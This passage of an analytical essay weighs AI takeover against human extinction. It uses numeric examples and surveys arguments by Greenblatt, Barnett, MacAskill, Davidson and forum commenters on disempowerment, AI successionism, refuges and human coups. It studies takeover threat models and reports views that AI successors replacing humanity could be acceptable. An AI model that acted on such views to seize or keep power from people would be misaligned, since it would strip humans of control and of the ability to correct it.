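Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, thinks that moderate disagreements about how many people a takeover would kill should rarely change what anyone does. His example is a shift from a 10% to a 90% chance that a takeover causes extinction, or the reverse. Either way, people would lose power and the future would probably be much worse.

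The model supports him if disempowered futures are worth little. With d at 0.1, raising the chance of extinction from 10% to 90% increases the gain from halving the chance of takeover only from 0.091 to 0.099. But with d at 0.9, the gain rises almost fivefold, from 0.019 to 0.091. So people who think life under AI rule would be fine have good reason to care whether a takeover would cause extinction.

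The death toll also matters when choosing between projects that would save lives without preventing a takeover. If a rogue AI spread a disease, for example, vaccines and protective equipment could save lives even if AI systems took over later. The same spending would achieve much less if AI systems were likely to take over without killing people.

The distinction between extinction and disempowerment matters most to people who want to save as many people now alive as possible. Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about half of all people on average, so a 20% chance of one amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Halving that chance would save 400 million lives on average. Halving the chance that a takeover causes extinction would save about 130 million, assuming that 35% of the people spared from extinction would die anyway, the share he expects to die in takeovers that don't cause extinction.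 By this measure, halving the chance of a takeover is about three times as valuable as halving the chance that a takeover causes extinction, much less than the factor of 37.

Such a person might also oppose slowing down AI. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If safe, advanced AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would save lives overall only if it lowered the risk of takeover enough to prevent more than 60 million expected deaths.

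| Share of people a takeover would kill, on average | Fall in takeover risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3 percentage points |
| 50% | 1.5 percentage points |
| 90% | 0.8 percentage points |

A delay that lowered the risk of takeover by two percentage points would be worthwhile if a takeover killed half of everyone, but not if it killed a quarter. So the kind of disagreement that Greenblatt considers unimportant could determine whether this person supports a delay. The calculation strongly favours haste, because it assumes that a technology would end all deaths at once, which none would, and that losing power would not harm the survivors.

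### What a future without control would be worth

People disagree about the value of a future in which humans are disempowered partly because they care about different things. Matthew Barnett compares three moral views in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024).

If the people now alive matter most, alignment is valuable because they would benefit from AI that shares their preferences. But delays are harmful, because people would die waiting for the medicine and wealth that AI could provide. If the survival of the human species matters most, long delays can be worthwhile. On this view, it would be acceptable to postpone a cure for ageing by 100 years to make extinction one percentage point less likely, even though billions of people would die in the meantime.

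Barnett thinks the value of alignment is uncertain and might be close to zero if all well-being matters equally, whoever has it, because AI systems that replaced humans could have good lives of their own. He rejects the view that puts the human species first, which is a large part of why he doesn't favour slowing AI.

His list leaves out self-government. Someone who values it highly could rate a disempowered future poorly even if everyone in it were healthy and rich. Others would give up self-government willingly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes growing support for "AI successionists", who accept or welcome AI replacing humanity, and warns that an ideology of handing over humanity's goals to AI might soon spread.

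#### Could AI successors have good lives?

Barnett quotes an earlier essay by Paul Christiano, who doubted that people should be happy for their AI descendants no matter what they chose to do. Christiano thought an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe in pursuit of its own version of profit was just as realistic a picture as AI systems making their own version of art.

Barnett replies that even an automated PepsiCo might be conscious and enjoy reaching its goals, much as a person can enjoy owning a luxury watch. Octopuses and humans probably evolved consciousness separately, which suggests to him that consciousness isn't rare. He also expects AI systems trained on human writing to have recognizable values, even if alignment fails.

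This is a good reason not to assume that an AI civilization would be worthless, but a weak reason to be indifferent about who is in control, because nobody knows whether such systems would be conscious or happy. If people stay in control, they can study the question and decide later to share the future with AI, whereas they could not correct a mistake after a permanent takeover.

Keeping humans in control might also harm AI systems. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems whose interests matter morally, it will be extremely hard to keep those systems safe for humans without mistreating them. If they are right, the value of a human-controlled future depends partly on how people treat AI systems.

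Counting AI lives also changes the worked example. The AI systems would exist whether or not they spared humans, so their lives count in both outcomes. Suppose that an AI civilization is worth 0.6 by itself and that surviving humans would add 0.05. Halving the chance of takeover then gains about 0.036, while halving the chance of extinction given takeover gains only about 0.001. So believing that AI lives would be valuable is not a reason to put preventing extinction ahead of preventing takeover. Someone can value a disempowered future at 0.9 and extinction at zero only if they care far more about human lives, or the survival of the species, than about anything the AI systems might experience.

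#### Could it be worse than extinction?

If a disempowered future is worse than extinction, its value is below zero, as in the last row of the table in the worked example. Preventing takeovers then matters even more, but keeping people alive after one makes things worse. Greenblatt thinks survivors would probably suffer a fate worse than death if an AI harmed them to carry out a threat, though he thinks AI systems are unlikely to actively want to harm people.

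Some people give suffering so much weight that they doubt the value of survival even under human control. In *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), an online debate about whether to work on preventing extinction or on improving the future, one participant feared that people might treat digital minds as they now treat farm animals. Another thought the far future would be bad on average, but rejected trying to cause extinction because it would break good rules, such as the rule against killing people. People with these concerns can still agree with almost everyone else about preventing takeovers and making the future less cruel.

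### A pandemic would leave no successor

If an AI takeover killed everyone, the AI systems would probably go on building a civilization, whereas a pandemic that killed everyone would leave nobody to do so. People who care only about humans would consider the two equally bad, but people who think that AI lives could be valuable would consider the pandemic worse.

Under the same values as before, with an AI civilization worth 0.6, lowering the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone by one percentage point gains about 0.009. Lowering the chance of a takeover by one point gains less than 0.004. If AI lives are worth nothing and disempowered people have a future worth 0.1, the gains are about 0.008 for the pandemic and 0.009 for the takeover.

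However, extinction through a pandemic is also less likely than AI takeover. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2008 survey of people at a conference on global catastrophes, whose median estimate was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction before 2100. Halving that risk would lower it by one percentage point, compared with ten points for halving the 20% risk of takeover. Even if AI successors would be valuable, halving the risk of takeover would gain about four times as much as halving the pandemic risk.

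MacAskill and Philip Trammell think that if a pandemic killed all humans, another species would more likely than not develop a civilization eventually. They also give about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. These estimates come from *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organization that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.

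The philosopher Andreas Mogensen is more doubtful about a second civilization. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), he found it plausible that evolution would rarely produce a species that builds up technology over generations, as humans do. If so, an engineered pandemic might be the main way intelligent life from Earth could end. Fin Moorhouse put the chance that such life would end this century at well under 1%, because he counted surviving AI systems as intelligent life and could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put the chance at about 90% without a worldwide ban on superintelligence, because he doubted that AI systems would be alive or matter morally.

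Moorhouse and Colbourn could agree about whether AI will kill everyone and still give very different estimates, because they count different things as extinction. A funder who used the wrong estimate could easily spend too much or too little on pandemic defence.

### MacAskill's case for improving the future

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, argues that people who care about the long-term future may focus too much on survival. According to MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, humanity will probably survive but achieve only a small fraction of what it could. He uses the formula

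value of the future ≈ S × F

where S is the chance of surviving this century and F is how good the future would be if people survived, as a share of the best feasible future.

Suppose that the chance of survival (S) is 80%, and that the value of the future if humanity survives (F) is 10% of the maximum. Closing a hundredth of the gap between S and 100% raises S by 0.2 percentage points, which adds 0.02 points of value. Closing a hundredth of the gap between F and 100% raises F by 0.9 percentage points, which adds 0.72 points of value, or 36 times as much. This ratio depends heavily on the chance of survival.

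| Chance of survival (S), with F at 10% | Gain from improving the future, relative to improving survival |
|---|---|
| 95% | 171 times |
| 80% | 36 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 20% | 2.25 times |
| 10% | Equal |

MacAskill uses "survival" to mean avoiding anything that locks in a future of almost no value. Forethought draws the line at 0.1% of the value of the best feasible future. He would count a takeover by a worthless AI civilization as a failure to survive, even if some people lived on. But a takeover that left a future worth 1% of the best would count as survival, and preventing it would count as improving the future. His distinction between survival and flourishing therefore differs from the one between extinction and lost control, and much of AI safety could count as work on either survival or flourishing.

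MacAskill also thinks fewer people will work on improving the future than on ensuring survival. Most people badly want to stay alive, so he expects spending on survival to grow as the dangers become clearer. Hardly anyone worries about moral mistakes society might be making thousands of years from now. Forethought guesses that efforts to improve the future are 10 to 100 times as neglected as efforts to ensure survival.

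Another argument implies that preventing a catastrophe is less valuable than it seems. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best possible, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run. The future they saved is therefore worth only 1.9% on average, compared with an overall average of 10%. This argument is sound if badly run worlds are both more dangerous and less promising. But a dangerous world could also be a promising one if AI is powerful enough to raise both the risks and the possible benefits.

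MacAskill favours projects such as preventing people from using AI to stage coups, deciding what character and legal rights AI systems should have, and agreeing on rules for the use of space. He wants to reach what he calls *viatopia* instead of choosing one ideal future now. In viatopia, existential risk is very low, many moral views can thrive, and society can still guide itself toward whatever turns out to be best.

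### Replies from people who put survival first

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, replied to MacAskill that survival is much less certain than he assumes. Herd argued that nobody who looks closely at the difficulty of aligning superhuman AI can justify a risk estimate below 10%, and that people grow more pessimistic the longer they study it. Another commenter objected that people who reject the arguments for doom have little reason to stay in the field and publicize their views, so those who remain are a biased sample.

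In the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill replied that he put the risk at a little under 20%, and that with F at 10% his argument works for any risk below 90%. The table shows that he is right about the formula. But if the chance of survival is only 50%, the advantage of improving the future falls from 36 times to nine, and it disappears if improving the future is nine times as hard to make progress on as reducing the risk.

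The best reason to put survival first is that improving good futures is harder in practice. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wrote in Tremlett's discussion thread that improving them is probably more important but much less tractable. Forethought accepts that its case is most likely to fail on tractability. One company or foundation can pay for alignment research or build a bunker, but rules for space or AI rights would need laws and probably treaties. Work on improving good futures might also take years to produce results, so it looks better if human-level AI is at least three years away.

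Participants also disagreed about how permanent any improvement would be. Mogensen pointed out that extinction lasts forever, while later generations could undo a change in values or institutions. MacAskill replied that AI could make institutions permanent, for example by enforcing their rules or keeping their rulers alive. He considers such lock-in more likely this century than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely. If MacAskill is right, preventing a bad lock-in could matter as much as preventing extinction, and it is nearly the same task as preventing permanent disempowerment.

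Two other commenters doubted that the desire to survive would protect people. MacAskill had argued that existential risk can be high only if people fail badly at pursuing their own interests. Rohin Shah replied that such failures are normal whenever people need foresight. David Mathers added that a disaster wouldn't require most people to be irrational, because each company might expect others to build dangerous AI if it held back. One leading company that was too optimistic about safety could be enough.

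Finally, Ben West argued that preventing extinction is one of the few goals that almost certainly helps. Giving rights to digital minds could protect them from abuse, but if they then vastly outnumbered humans, people would lose power almost at once. A commenter, JackM, replied that a world full of happy digital beings could be a flourishing one even if humans had no power in it. He quoted the philosopher Peter Singer as saying he would side with aliens invading Earth if they would be happier here than humans. Mathers called Singer's view "pretty chilling". People who agree with Singer will want different laws about AI from those who agree with Mathers, even if they make the same predictions.

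MacAskill and his critics still have good reason to agree on preventing takeovers. A society that has permanently lost control cannot guide itself toward a better future, and MacAskill himself describes viatopia as a state with very low existential risk.

### Refuges, gradual decline and human rulers

Fear of extinction is a better reason to build refuges than fear of losing control to AI, though mostly for disasters in which nothing hunts for survivors. Someone who mainly fears losing control should support refuges only as protection against catastrophes other than an AI takeover.

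The priorities are nearly reversed for a gradual decline. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that kings who once had absolute power became figureheads with little room to act. Keeping humans in charge on paper might therefore not be enough. Governments would have to keep relying on people for something hard to replace, such as tax revenue or military service.

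A country that did this alone could fall behind its rivals, so doing it would probably take an agreement between countries, which no single foundation could bring about with its money. Someone who expects a gradual decline to end in extinction, as Andrew Critch does, should still give this work a high priority. For someone who expects everyone to survive in comfort, the work is worth doing only if self-government matters for its own sake or helps keep that comfort secure.

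The framings differ most in how much priority they give to stopping humans from using AI to seize power. A dictator would probably keep people alive, so a funder who looked only at extinction might ignore the danger. But Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans toward thinking that rule by a human would be worse than rule by AI. He argues that companies reward AI systems for being kind and honest, while evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness. People who seize power are also likely to be unusually ruthless, and some might be cruel or vengeful.

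Davidson acknowledges strong arguments that AI takeover would be worse. If an AI takes over, its training has failed in at least one important way, and its values might be much stranger than any human's. Future systems may also learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success but do little to encourage kindness. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had considered the question earlier and concluded that human rule would probably be better. A human ruler also has more reason than an AI to want other humans around. Davidson's case makes human coups a serious concern, but it is too uncertain to settle whether they would be worse than AI takeover.

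One of Davidson's ideas would help under both framings. Companies could train an AI programmer in a simulated firm with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grade it on its honesty and kindness as well as its code. He expects this to make the AI less likely to seize power, and more likely to create a good future if it did.

However, alignment research could make a human coup easier, because a dictator needs AI that obeys. Suppose it cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 10% but raises the chance of a human one from 5% to 10%. If people's future would be worth 0.1 under either kind of ruler, the extra risk of a human takeover cancels about half the gain. An AI trained to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally would avoid much of this problem, but the people who trained it might want an exception for themselves.
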